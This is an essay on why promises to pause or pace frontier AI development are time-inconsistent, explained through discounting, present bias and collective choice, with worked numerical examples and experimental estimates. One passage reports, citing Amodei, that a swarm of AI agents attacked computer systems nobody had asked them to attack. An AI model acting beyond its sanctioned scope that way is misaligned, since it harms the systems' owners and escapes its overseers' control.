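# Political short-termism, present bias and time-inconsistent AI safety commitments

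## What it means for a promise to slow down later to be time-inconsistent

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one today but the decision-maker will not want to carry it out later, even if nothing unexpected happens in the meantime. Suppose a government announces in December 2026 that in December 2029 it will halt the training of frontier AI models, those at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Ministers believe that companies need three years to prepare, and that by then the models will be dangerous enough to justify the losses from a halt. In December 2029, the danger and the likely losses are both about what the ministers expected, but the government declines to order the halt.

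The announcement may have been sincere, but a sincere promise can fail even when nothing unexpected happens. The way economists describe choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times helps explain how.

### Why steady discounting never breaks a promise

Discounting means giving less weight to a cost or benefit because it comes later. The discount factor is the weight a decision-maker gives today to something that arrives one period later. With a factor of 0.9 a year, 100 units of benefit next year count for 90 now. Exponential discounting applies the same factor again for each further year, so 100 units count for 81 if they arrive in two years and 72.9 if they arrive in three. According to the lecture slides *Procrastination Talk* (2014), this standard model goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928 and Paul Samuelson in 1937.

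A government that discounts exponentially may care very little about the future, but it will not change its ranking of two options just because time has passed. Suppose the halt causes a loss of 100 units in December 2029 and adds 120 units of safety a year later.

- Seen from 2026, the cost is 0.9³ × 100 = 72.9 and the benefit is 0.9⁴ × 120 = 78.7, so the halt is worth ordering.
- Seen from 2029, the cost is 100 and the benefit is 0.9 × 120 = 108, so the halt is still worth ordering.

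The benefit exceeds the cost by 8 per cent both times, because three years of waiting raise both figures in the same proportion. A more impatient government, with a factor of 0.8, would refuse the halt in 2029 (96 against 100). It would also have refused in 2026 (49.2 against 51.2), and so would never have made the promise. Steady impatience therefore explains why governments do too little about distant dangers, but not why they promise to act and then back out.

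Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, called constant discounting "the harmony case". Under it, someone deciding in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 makes the same division that they would make in 1957. The two decisions can differ when the discount depends on how far off a date is and does not grow at a constant rate. Strotz gave the example of looking forward to champagne on September 26. If the date matters because it is a birthday, its weight stays the same as it approaches. If it matters less now only because it is months away, its weight may rise as the months go by, and it may rise faster than the weight of later dates. The usual modern model of this kind of discounting, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, gives extra weight to the present.

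### Wanting to overrule one's later self

People can change their minds without being inconsistent in this sense. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, illustrates the difference with hotel guests. A guest who expects to want to watch a film tonight normally makes sure that the room has a television. Schelling was interested in the guest who expects the same desire and asks for a room without a television, to keep himself from acting on it. A government that promises a halt in 2029 and foresees that it will then be reluctant is like this second guest.

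Not every government foresees this. Economists call a decision-maker naive if it does not expect its own reversal, and sophisticated if it does and plans around it. Strotz wrote that a sophisticated person can "precommit", by closing off the later option or attaching a penalty to it. They can also give up on the ideal plan and choose the best plan they will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. A government that plans this way might promise a three-month halt that it expects to carry out instead of a two-year halt that it does not.

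A commitment device is a present arrangement that removes a later option or penalises it. Schelling's *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* gives everyday examples, including giving a friend one's car keys and ordering lunch in advance. A law under which every licence to train a frontier model lapses on 1 December 2029 would also be a commitment device, though a weak one if the legislature could easily repeal it. A credible commitment is a promise that others expect the promiser to keep, because the promiser will have an interest in keeping it or little power to break it. A press conference neither penalises a government for breaking its promise nor prevents it from doing so, but it does stake the government's reputation. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, counted this as a potent form of commitment, provided that the public can see both the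 promise and the outcome.

These ideas have two separate origins in the mid-1950s. Strotz, who took as an epigraph Odysseus's order that his crew bind him fast, wrote about consumers who abandon their own savings plans. Thomas Schelling wrote about adversaries. *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling's short 1993 memoir, traces his idea of commitment to graduate school, when he was reading reviews of a founding book of game theory. Five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations then gave him examples. The resulting essay argued that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up freedom of choice, and from the 1970s Schelling applied the same reasoning to smokers, dieters and people who cannot get out of bed. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) brought governments into the theory. It showed that a government that chooses the best policy afresh at each moment can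 end up worse off, by its own standards, than one that follows a rule. The economics Nobel committee (2004) treated this as the paper's key insight when it honoured the pair.

### Four reasons for a broken promise

The government of 2029 might decline to order the halt for any of four reasons. These reasons need different remedies, but they can look identical from outside because in each case a minister says that the time is not right.

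In 2026 the cost and benefit of the halt are both distant, and ministers weigh them calmly. In 2029 the cost is immediate, in lost growth and angry companies, while the benefit is still to come, so ministers who favour the present give the cost more weight. Strotz observed that people with such preferences often plan to start being frugal later, and quoted the familiar opening "I resolve, starting next…". The United States Army of the time offered volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which attracted people who wanted to join but not to start serving yet. A halt three years away appeals to a cabinet for a similar reason. The remedy is to make the decision binding while the halt is still distant. Strotz gave a reason to favour the earlier judgement, which is that people can be trusted to allocate sensibly among future dates as long as none of them is close.

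A change of government can make a promised halt time-inconsistent even if nobody's preferences change. If one party promises the halt, and another wins the 2028 election with ministers who never wanted it, each government may be consistent while the state is not. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers who share an estate. The eldest decides how to divide the year's proceeds, and each year the eldest dies and the next takes over. The brother in charge can set up an irrevocable trust, or lavish money on his favourites now, knowing that they will soon be out of favour. Outgoing governments have much the same choice. A government can foresee that it might lose an election, so a promise that depends on winning is unreliable from the start.

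Binding one's successors is harder to justify than binding oneself. Most people would readily drag a friend out of bed if the friend had asked them to the night before. Schelling was uneasy even about that case, because people write about the problem while they are awake, and nobody speaks for the sleeper who would rather stay in bed. His objection is stronger for a newly elected government, which can speak for itself and has voters behind it. Support for the halt in more than one party, or an institution that outlasts a parliament, would help the promise survive a change of government. A penalty on the ministers who made the promise does nothing once they have left office.

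**Incentives that shift once others have acted on the promise.** Suppose the government promised its halt to persuade a rival state to stop training first, and the rival stops in 2028. By 2029 the promise has achieved its purpose, and going ahead with the halt would give up a lead. The ministers now do better by breaking their word, even though their patience and values haven't changed. Kydland and Prescott wrote that failures of this type are "not due to myopia"; their example is a government that wants a flood plain left empty but will build levees once people have put houses there. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stressed that their result holds even in a society of identical households, where there is no internal conflict of interest. Teaching ministers to value the future more would not help here, because the promise lacks someone able to enforce it.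 Schelling illustrated this with the right to be sued, a corporate privilege that sounds like a burden but gives a firm "the power to make a promise"; without it, nobody would lend to the firm. Likewise, a rival state that expects the government to renege will not stop first.

Suppose instead that the government drops the halt because of new information: in 2028 researchers find a reliable way to verify that a model is safe, or the rival state turns out to have been training in secret. The government may be right to drop it. If the ministers of 2026 would have written this exception into the promise had they known what the ministers of 2029 know, the earlier and later governments don't disagree, and there is no time inconsistency.

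Only new information passes that test. Tilted preferences, turnover and shifted incentives fail it because the earlier government could have foreseen the reversal and would still have objected to it. The possibility of new information is also the reason to be wary of very tight commitments. Strotz thought the puzzle was why people do not bind themselves more often, and his answer was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open.

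Information can also push towards caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He said he now thought otherwise because AI was playing a growing part in building its own successors, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. This seems to be a legitimate change of course. But a government or company that wants out of a promise for any other reason will also say that circumstances have changed, which is always true in AI. Outsiders can judge the excuse far more easily if the promise stated beforehand which circumstances would count.

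### Pauses, pacing, dates and triggers

A pause is a temporary stop to training or developing more capable frontier models. Pacing means slowing the rate at which capabilities advance without stopping development; Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Public discussion conflates the two. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay, while the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) called it a pause. Pacing is the better word because the company delayed one training run and continued its research.

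A deferred pause is a promise to pause at a later date or when a stated condition is met. It is the type most exposed to time inconsistency, because whoever makes the promise gives up nothing until the pause begins. An immediate pause is also exposed after its first day. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. Whoever ordered such a pause would have to choose it again every month that the talks went on.

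Pacing splits one large decision to slow down into many small ones, which may make the promise easier to believe. Schelling observed that a threat to cut off all foreign aid is hard to take seriously because carrying it out would be too painful for both sides, whereas a donor will actually make a small cut for each small misuse of funds, and the first few cuts make the later ones credible. A company that holds back each new model for a fixed period builds up a record in the same way, while a government that has promised one large halt in 2029 has no record until then. However, each small step gains little time. Lifland estimates that barring every newly improved model from AI research for its first 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of that research by about two months.

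A deferred promise also needs something to bring it into force. A date is easy to observe and leaves no room for dispute, but a halt fixed for December 2029 may come too late or turn out to be unnecessary. A trigger, an observable condition meant to bring the commitment into force, can follow the danger more closely, but somebody has to decide whether the condition has been met. Schelling warned that if the limits are not "carefully and objectively defined", the party making a threat and the party threatened will share an interest, when the time comes to decide, in finding that nobody has crossed them. A finance ministry and an AI company reviewing an ambiguous safety test in 2029 would likewise both have good reason to agree that it did not clearly meet the condition for a halt.

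In Schelling's example, the administrators of the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to post-war Europe, announced in 1950 that countries with sound policies would get more aid and the others less. They had not fixed the base amounts, so no one could have checked afterwards whether a country had gained or lost, and the announcement was not very convincing. Schelling advised attaching a commitment to something visible, even if it is not what one really cares about, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. The amount of computing power spent on AI research is likewise visible, though it is not the real concern. Lifland prefers capping it to blocking models whose capabilities outrun their safeguards, and thinks that contested judgement calls about which models to block are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

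The trigger for a promise to slow down can be a date or, at the other extreme, a condition that only the promiser can observe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because AI can be built safely, and added in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". It would be unfair to read this remark in an essay as a contract, but it is still a deferred promise, and its trigger is the company's own belief at a time when believing differently would mean losing its business.

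## How present bias reverses a plan to pause AI later

A promised pause can fail on its start date simply because its downsides are no longer distant. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) give an everyday example in *Doing It Now or Later*. Suppose that in February people must choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They think virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that on 1 April most people would rather put the work off, even though it would then take an hour longer. This is called a preference reversal. A person prefers one option while both are in the future, then switches when that option becomes immediate, without having learned anything new.

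Unlike steady discounting, present bias can produce such a reversal. It means giving extra weight to what happens now over everything later, beyond ordinary discounting.

### Two formulas for present bias

Psychologists who studied how animals respond to delay proposed hyperbolic discounting in the 1960s and 1970s. It gives a benefit t years away a weight of 1/(1+αt), where a larger α means steeper discounting. With α at 1, a benefit counts for half as much as it would today if it comes next year, a third if it comes the year after and a quarter the year after that. The first year of delay removes half of the value, while the third removes a quarter of what is left. Harstad (2019), in *Discounting*, expresses this weighting as a yearly factor, 1 − α/(1+αt), which rises towards 1 as t grows. Someone who discounts like this cares a lot whether a benefit comes this year or next but hardly cares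 whether it comes in 2046 or 2047.

Economists mostly use a simpler formula, quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The present has a weight of 1, and a period t steps ahead has a weight of β × δ^t, with β below 1. δ is the ordinary discount factor, and β reduces the weight of every future period by the same proportion. If each period is a year, β is 0.6 and δ is 0.95, the weights are 1, 0.57, 0.54 and 0.51. They fall by 43 per cent in the first year and by 5 per cent in each year after that. If β were 1, this would be exponential discounting.

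In *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Sarver (2024) credits the formula to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and Laibson (1997). Phelps and Pollak used it to describe generations that care imperfectly about their successors, and Laibson later applied it to choices within one person's life. The AI pause example below is an illustration with invented costs and benefits, and it makes the unrealistic assumption that a government has one set of preferences, as a single person would.

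### A pause that looks worthwhile until the day

Suppose that a pause costs c when the government imposes it and avoids an expected harm of b one year later. Seen from T years before the pause, the cost has a weight of βδ^T and the benefit a weight of βδ^(T+1). The pause is worth promising if

βδ^(T+1) × b > βδ^T × c, which simplifies to δb > c.

The β cancels because both the cost and the benefit are still in the future. On the day of the pause, the cost has a weight of 1 while the benefit, a year off, has a weight of βδ. The government will go ahead only if βδb > c. It therefore makes a sincere promise and breaks it whenever the cost lies between the two thresholds:

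βδb < c < δb.

Take β = 0.6, δ = 0.95, c = 10 and b = 14.

- Three years ahead, the cost counts for 5.14 and the benefit for 6.84, so the government promises the pause.
- One year ahead, the cost counts for 5.70 and the benefit for 7.58, so it still means to keep the promise.
- On the day, the cost counts for 10 and the benefit for 7.98, so it refuses.

The pause was as costly and as useful as the government had expected. But in the last year, the weight the government gave the cost rose from 0.57 to 1, while the weight it gave the benefit rose only from 0.54 to 0.57.

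Under the hyperbolic formula, the government changes its mind earlier. With α at 1 and the same c and b, the pause stops looking worthwhile 18 months before it is due, when the discounted cost and benefit both equal 4. This affects when the promise can be written into law. If ministers' preferences follow the quasi-hyperbolic formula, they will still vote for a binding law on the eve of the pause, but if their preferences are hyperbolic, they will no longer do so in the last 18 months.

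A promised pause fails if its cost is more than β times its discounted benefit, δb, but less than δb itself. If β is 0.6, a pause that costs half of its discounted benefit survives, but one that costs four-fifths of it does not. Present bias undoes pauses that are only moderately worthwhile, so lowering the cost of a pause also makes the promise more believable.

The same thing can happen when the choice is how far to slow down. Harstad applies quasi-hyperbolic discounting to a country deciding how much to pollute, when some of the pollution does damage for years. When the country chooses today's emissions, the benefit is immediate and β reduces the weight it gives to the later damage. When it plans next year's emissions, both the benefit and the damage lie ahead, so β doesn't affect the comparison. The country therefore always prefers to start polluting less tomorrow. A government that paces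 AI development would likewise plan, every year, to slow it more the next year.

### Putting the pause off again and again

The government in the example above could pause on only one date. If it can instead choose each year between pausing now and pausing later, what it does depends largely on whether it is sophisticated, meaning that it foresees its own future behaviour, or naive, meaning that it does not. In Laibson (2018), a sophisticated smoker admits, "I won't quit smoking next week, though I wish I would." The naive smoker is sure of quitting next week, despite having failed for years.

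O'Donoghue and Rabin compare the two with an example about someone who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better every week, from one worth 3 to one worth 13. We can adapt their example to a government that must pause AI development once, by period 4 at the latest. Pausing costs 3 in period 1, 5 in period 2, 8 in period 3 and 13 in period 4, perhaps because companies have more money at stake each time. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, every later cost counts for half. The benefit is the same whenever the pause happens and always comes later, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

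A government that plans consistently (β = 1) pauses in period 1 because the cost is lowest then. The other two governments compare the cost of pausing now with half the cost they expect if they wait.

| Period | Cost of pausing now | Cost of waiting, to a naive government | Cost of waiting, to a sophisticated government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (expects to pause in period 2) | 2.5 (expects to pause in period 2) |
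| 2 | 5 | 4 (expects to pause in period 3) | 6.5 (expects to pause in period 4) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (must pause in period 4) | 6.5 (must pause in period 4) |
| 4 | 13 | No choice left | No choice left |

In each of the first three periods, the naive government judges that waiting has a lower cost than pausing now, and it sincerely intends to pause in the next period. It ends up pausing in period 4 at a cost of 13, more than four times the cost of pausing in period 1.

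The sophisticated government works backwards. It knows that in period 3 it would rather wait (8 against 6.5), so if it doesn't pause in period 2, it won't pause until period 4. It therefore pauses in period 2, at a cost of 5, because 5 is less than 6.5. In period 1 it knows it will pause in period 2, so it waits (3 against 2.5).

The exact period should not be taken too seriously, because a small change to the example alters it. If the government had to pause by period 3, the sophisticated planner would pause in period 1. Sarver also calls this planner's alternation between acting and waiting a bit strange and potentially unrealistic. But O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, for this kind of one-off task, a sophisticated planner never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences.

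Planners who know they are present-biased may still delay if they underestimate the bias. Sarver reworks the example for planners whose true β is 0.5 but who believe it will be higher in future. If they believe it will be 0.625 or more, they behave like the fully naive planner and wait until period 4. A cabinet could admit that governments tend to put off hard decisions, allow for some of that tendency in its plans, and still bear the full 13.

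### Fixed dates and disputable triggers

In the story about the report, the employer requires it within four weeks, but there may be nobody who can make a government pause in period 4. Suppose that the pause is worth 20 and that the government can abandon it altogether. In period 4 the government counts the benefit as 10 and the cost as 13, so it refuses to pause. The naive government waited three times, believing it would pause later, and now it never pauses.

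The sophisticated government foresees that refusal and pauses in period 1. It knows that in period 2 it would wait for period 3, and that it would then pause because the benefit (10) would still exceed the cost (8). In period 1, pausing is worth 7 (10 minus 3), while waiting until period 3 is worth 6 (half the difference between 20 and 8).

A fixed date gives a promise something close to a final period. Since nobody can dispute that the date has passed, the embarrassment of missing it may be enough to change the decision. In the earlier example, the government valued refusing at 10 and pausing at 7.98, so a political penalty worth more than 2.02 on the day would have made it pause. If the penalty comes a year later, perhaps at an election, the government discounts it by βδ, so it has to be worth more than 3.54. *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017)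 shows that well-placed penalties can make a present-biased planner follow its plan without ever incurring them. But a naive government sees no reason to accept a penalty, since it expects to pause anyway.

People seem to want deadlines. In *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2019) studied students who had to complete tasks by a fixed date and found a robust demand for self-imposed deadlines. At least some of the students evidently expected to put the work off.

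If the wording of a trigger is open to dispute, a reluctant government can delay a pause without breaking its promise. Suppose it has promised to pause once a model shows "dangerous autonomous capabilities", and a model now gives mixed results. The government can order another round of tests, which may cause it little or no embarrassment. It then chooses between pausing now and pausing after the next tests, as in the example with rising costs, but with no period 4. Ministers may sincerely intend each round of tests to be the last. The promise would be harder to evade if it named a decision-maker and a deadline, and if the pause began automatically when the deadline passed without a decision.

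### How large present bias is

In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) found significant present bias over effort but very limited time inconsistency over money. They had people choose over several weeks how to schedule tedious tasks, and ran a companion study with payments. The difference is not surprising, because people can spend money after the day they receive it, but they feel the effort of a task on the day they do it.

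Two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, agree on the direction of the bias but not on its size. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates from experiments in which people divide rewards or work between two dates. The average β was close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort, though only nine studies measured effort. They also found signs that researchers were more likely to report results that showed present bias. Two ways of correcting for this put β for effort at 0.90 and 0.93, while a third put it at 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from no bias. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, drew on 86 studies and, after a similar correction, estimated β at 0.938 for money. For non-monetary rewards they estimated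 0.750, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.643 to 0.857. Present bias was stronger for effort than for money, and stronger still for other rewards, such as things people consume.

The table below applies these estimates to the two examples. The third column gives the value of the pause's benefit on the day the pause is due, for comparison with its cost of 10. The last column uses a rule from Sarver's lecture that, when the benefit stays the same, a naive planner puts a task off if next period's cost is less than 1/β times the present cost.

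| Source of β | β | Benefit on the day (cost is 10) | A naive government keeps waiting if the cost rises each period by less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.60 | 7.98 | 67% |
| Cheung and colleagues, non-monetary rewards | 0.75 | 9.98 | 33% |
| Imai and colleagues, effort | 0.88–0.91 | 11.7–12.1 | 10–14% |
| Cheung and colleagues, money | 0.938 | 12.5 | 6.6% |

The β of 0.6 in the worked example therefore implies a stronger present bias than the average in either meta-analysis. The government abandons the pause when the day comes only if β is below about 0.75, which is almost exactly the estimate for non-monetary rewards. With the β for money, it would keep its promise. At that level, a government breaks a single promise only when the cost comes within about 6 per cent of the discounted benefit.

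Repeated delay can do far more damage. Suppose a naive government with a β of 0.938 decides every month whether to pause, and the cost of pausing rises by 5 per cent a month. It will wait every time, and after two years the cost will have more than tripled. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, when costs are immediate, even a very small present bias can severely harm a naive person, while it does little harm to a sophisticated one. Steeply rising costs are safer because they can make even a naive government act immediately. With β at 0.75 and costs of 3, 5, 8 and 13, it would pause in period 1, because waiting would raise the cost by two-thirds and it would accept a rise of at most one-third.

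Most people seem to be somewhere between naive and sophisticated. Cerrone (2026) and co-authors ran a three-day online experiment in which participants typed out strings of characters for small payments. Participants chose 14 per cent fewer tasks when the work was for the same day, but had predicted only 10 per cent fewer. They foresaw most of their bias. Sarver's partly naive planners show that this can be as harmful as foreseeing none of it.

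Certainty may strengthen present bias. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, first two days ahead and then when the work was imminent. The bias was far greater when the immediate consequence was certain. This may matter for a pause, because the loss of business is close to certain while the harm it avoids is only probable.

Any of these numbers would be very hard to apply to governments. The "present" in an experiment is very short: Imai and colleagues cite work in which a delay of a few hours greatly reduced present bias. A halt that a cabinet orders today will usually begin weeks or months later, so by the laboratory's standard all of its drawbacks are in the future. The immediate drawback for ministers is more likely to be political, such as a furious call from a chief executive or a bad headline the next morning. The experiments also measure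 individuals, and a group's decisions can be present-biased even if its members are not.

### An unknown hazard can make discount rates fall

A planner can discount the distant future at a lower rate than the near future without being biased. Suppose that every year there is some chance that a rival state will release an equally dangerous model, after which a pause would avoid no harm. The government thinks this yearly chance is either zero or 60 per cent, with equal probability.

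The probability that the pause will still be useful is then 70 per cent after one year, 58 per cent after two, 53 per cent after three and 51 per cent after four. Like a hyperbolic discount function, it falls sharply at first and then hardly at all, because if the rival still has not released its model after several years, the yearly chance of release is probably zero. Harstad shows more generally that when the right discount rate is uncertain, the effective rate falls over time towards the lowest possible one. If the possible hazard rates follow an exponential distribution with mean α, the average chance of survival to time t is exactly 1/(1+αt), which is the hyperbolic formula.

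This is a good reason not to treat a falling discount rate as proof of irrationality, but it does not explain why a government would break its promise. In the earlier example, the pause has a cost of 10 in the third year and a benefit of 14 in the fourth. With no other discounting, the cost counts for 5.3 at the start and the benefit for 7.2, so the pause is worth promising. By the time the pause is due, three years have passed without a release. A government that learns from this will put the probability of no hazard at 94 per cent, value the benefit at 13.5 and go ahead. A government that still thought both hazards equally likely would refuse, because it would value the benefit at 70 per cent of 14, or 9.8, which is less than the cost.

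A government that updates its beliefs properly therefore carries out its plan unless the rival releases its model, an exception it would have accepted from the start. An observer who sees only that the government cares much more about this year than next could still mistake the effect of an unknown hazard for present bias. To identify present bias, the observer would need to see the government reverse a decision when no relevant news had arrived.

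### When present bias favours restricting AI

In the examples so far, a pause hurts now and helps later. If AI's harms come before its benefits, present bias instead makes a pause more attractive. Suppose AI causes layoffs and raises power bills this year, while the medicines and economic growth it makes possible come later. A restriction then brings immediate relief but reduces future benefits.

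Reversing the first example shows this. Suppose a restriction brings relief worth 10 on the day it is imposed and forgoes benefits worth 14 a year later, again with β at 0.6 and δ at 0.95. In advance, the forgone benefits outweigh the relief by 13.3 to 10, so the government promises not to restrict AI. On the day, those benefits count for only 7.98, so it breaks its promise and imposes the restriction.

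O'Donoghue and Rabin show that foresight can make this kind of mistake worse. In another version of their example, someone has a coupon for one film, and the films are again worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. The consistent planner waits for the best film. With β at 0.5, the naive planner gives in a week early, because 8 now beats half of 13. The sophisticated planner watches the worst film in the first week. He knows he would give in during the third week, so in the second week he would take 5 rather than wait for half of 8. In the first week he is therefore choosing between 3 now and half of 5 next week, and he takes the 3. A government with enough political support for only one restriction might similarly use that support on a weak measure now, because it does not trust itself to hold out for a better one.

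Present bias does not always favour AI companies, so this objection is partly right. But pausing the training of new frontier models would do little for people who have already lost their jobs to existing ones. A ban on new data centres, or limits on replacing staff with AI, would bring quicker relief. The same present-biased government could therefore rush to block a data centre while it keeps putting off a pause in training.

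## How groups become present-biased when their members are not

The examples so far gave a government one set of preferences. A real cabinet has many members, who may soon lose office. Even if every minister discounts the future at a constant rate and would never abandon a plan of their own, the cabinet can promise a pause and then refuse to carry it out.

### Two consistent people with an inconsistent joint plan

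*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes a couple, Constantine and Patience, who choose whichever option gives them the larger combined benefit. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They can have 10 units of benefit each today or 15 each tomorrow.

- Today, the earlier option is worth 10 + 10 = 20 and the later one 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10.
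- If both options move back a day, the earlier one is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the later one 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15.

When that day comes, they will want the 10 again, though neither has changed their mind. Constantine always prefers the 10 and Patience always prefers the 15, but the strength of their preferences changes. When the choice is immediate, the 10 is better for Constantine by 2.5 and worse for Patience by 2, so he prevails. A day ahead, his gain is only 1.25 while her loss is still 1.6, so Patience prevails in decisions about the future.

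The same arithmetic applies to two ministers considering a pause that brings each of them a loss of 10 when it starts and a benefit of 15 a year later. They would refuse to pause this year, promise to pause next year, and refuse again when next year came.

Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of members' preferences is present-biased if at least two members with different discount factors have positive weight. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's weight on period t is 1/(1+t), which is the hyperbolic formula. A group's discounting can also be quasi-hyperbolic. If a quarter of a cabinet cares only about the present and the rest share a discount factor of δ, the cabinet's weight on each later period t is 0.75 × δ^t, so β is 0.75.

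The effect can be very small, however. Suppose two ministers have yearly discount factors of 0.90 and 0.98, and a pause would bring 100 units of benefit one year after it starts. Relative to the cost of the pause, that benefit counts for 94.5 units when they decide three years ahead and 94.0 on the day the pause starts. They would reverse their decision only if the cost and the discounted benefit were almost equal. Differences in patience matter more when the benefits are remote. If the benefit came after 20 years instead, it would count for 42.9 units three years ahead and 39.5 on the day.

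### Why a compromise discount factor does not solve the problem

The group could agree to always use one discount factor between its members'. It would then be consistent, but it would sometimes reject a plan that every member prefers. Jackson and Yariv show this with two people whose discount factors are 0 and 1, and a group that uses 0.5. Suppose that steady regulation of AI gives everyone 10 units in each of three years, while a deferred pause gives them 11, then 4, then 16. The impatient member, who counts only the first year, prefers the deferred pause by 11 to 10, and the patient one, who counts all three years equally, prefers it by 31 to 30. At the group's discount factor, the deferred pause is worth 17 and steady regulation 17.5, so the group rejects the pause.

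Their theorem generalises this to rules that combine the members' preferences into a single, smoothly varying utility function for the group. If such a rule is time-consistent and never overrides a unanimous preference, it must be dictatorial, meaning that it follows the preferences of one member, or of members who share a discount factor. The theorem assumes that each member discounts exponentially, that their discount factors differ, and that the same stream of outcomes affects them all and spans more than two periods. If the members were equally patient, the group could average their other preferences and remain consistent.

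In *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Pakhnin (2021) points out that even a group that always followed its median member would count as "dictatorial". The theorem also implicitly assumes that each member has the same influence at every date. Pakhnin's survey describes work by Millner and Heal showing that a planner can stay consistent by gradually shifting influence towards the patient members. The patient member's share of influence would have to rise from 50 per cent to 62 per cent after one day and 91 per cent after five. The calculation is the same as for the government that gradually learned that its rival was unlikely to release a dangerous model. But that government had evidence for changing its weights, whereas an impatient minister has no reason to accept less influence each year.

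*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) makes the related objection that assuming constant weights and a fixed common stream leaves out important ways of settling such conflicts. For example, the impatient minister might accept a pause in return for money to spend now.

Companies face the same problem. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) finds that a firm setting dividends for shareholders with different discount rates becomes time-inconsistent even if it just averages their preferences. Members of most groups probably do differ in patience. Pakhnin cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which 86.5 per cent of the variation in patience was between people in the same country.

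### How a majority can adopt a deferred pause and then repeal it

Voting causes a separate problem. The table below adds a third member, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a third plan, a deferred pause that allows more growth at first but gives less safety afterwards. The numbers follow an example from Jackson and Yariv.

| Plan | Benefit in years 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the impatient member (0) | Value to the middle member (0.5) | Value to the patient member (1) |
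|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady regulation | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Deferred pause | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Deferred pause, more growth first | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The impatient and patient members vote for the deferred pause over steady regulation. The impatient and middle members vote for the version with more growth over the deferred pause. The middle and patient members then vote for steady regulation over that version, which completes a cycle. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting produces such cycles whenever there are at least three members who differ only in patience and no majority shares a discount factor, unless something limits the plans on offer. Whoever sets the order of the votes may then decide the outcome. One way to avoid the cycle, which Pakhnin attributes to Beck (1978), is to let members vote only on one another's favourite plans, in which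 case the median member's plan wins.

The first of these votes suggests why deferred pauses are popular. The least patient member likes the extra growth now, the most patient likes the safety later, and both accept a bad second year. But if the group votes again when that year arrives, the deferred pause offers 4 that year and 16 the next, while a return to steady regulation offers 10 in each. The impatient member prefers 10 to 4, the middle member prefers 15 to 12, and the patient member is indifferent. The group repeals the pause by two votes to none, although nobody's preferences have changed.

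### Experiments on groups

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv also tested whether people who choose on behalf of others become present-biased. Sixty people in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles made 38 choices that each set payments for a group of three. Blue, red and grey tokens represented three successive periods, so nobody had to wait for money. Each member's exchange rates for the tokens represented a discount factor. For example, a member with a factor of 0.9 would get 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one.

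In one choice, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third got the same amount either way. The chooser could give the first two 105 blue tokens, worth 105 cents to each, or 160 red tokens, worth 32 and 144 cents. The blue tokens gave the larger total. In the delayed version, 105 red tokens were worth 21 and 95 cents, and 160 grey tokens were worth 6 and 130, so the later option, grey, gave the larger total. More than a third of the participants chose blue in the first version and grey in the second. Across all the paired choices, three quarters of the 60 participants were present-biased and only one was consistent.

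Anyone who always chose the larger total would have shown present bias, so the experiment mainly measured how people weigh others' interests. Just under a third acted as if they cared only about the total. The rest also disliked inequality, but most of them still reversed their choices as the theory predicts.

In *Fickle groups*, Chaudhry and Hussain (2024) asked 425 female community health workers in Pakistan to divide real household visits between two days, one week apart, either alone or in randomly formed pairs. The workers decided a week before the first day and again on that day. When deciding on the day, individuals assigned about 9 per cent fewer visits to it than they had in advance, and pairs assigned 13 per cent fewer.

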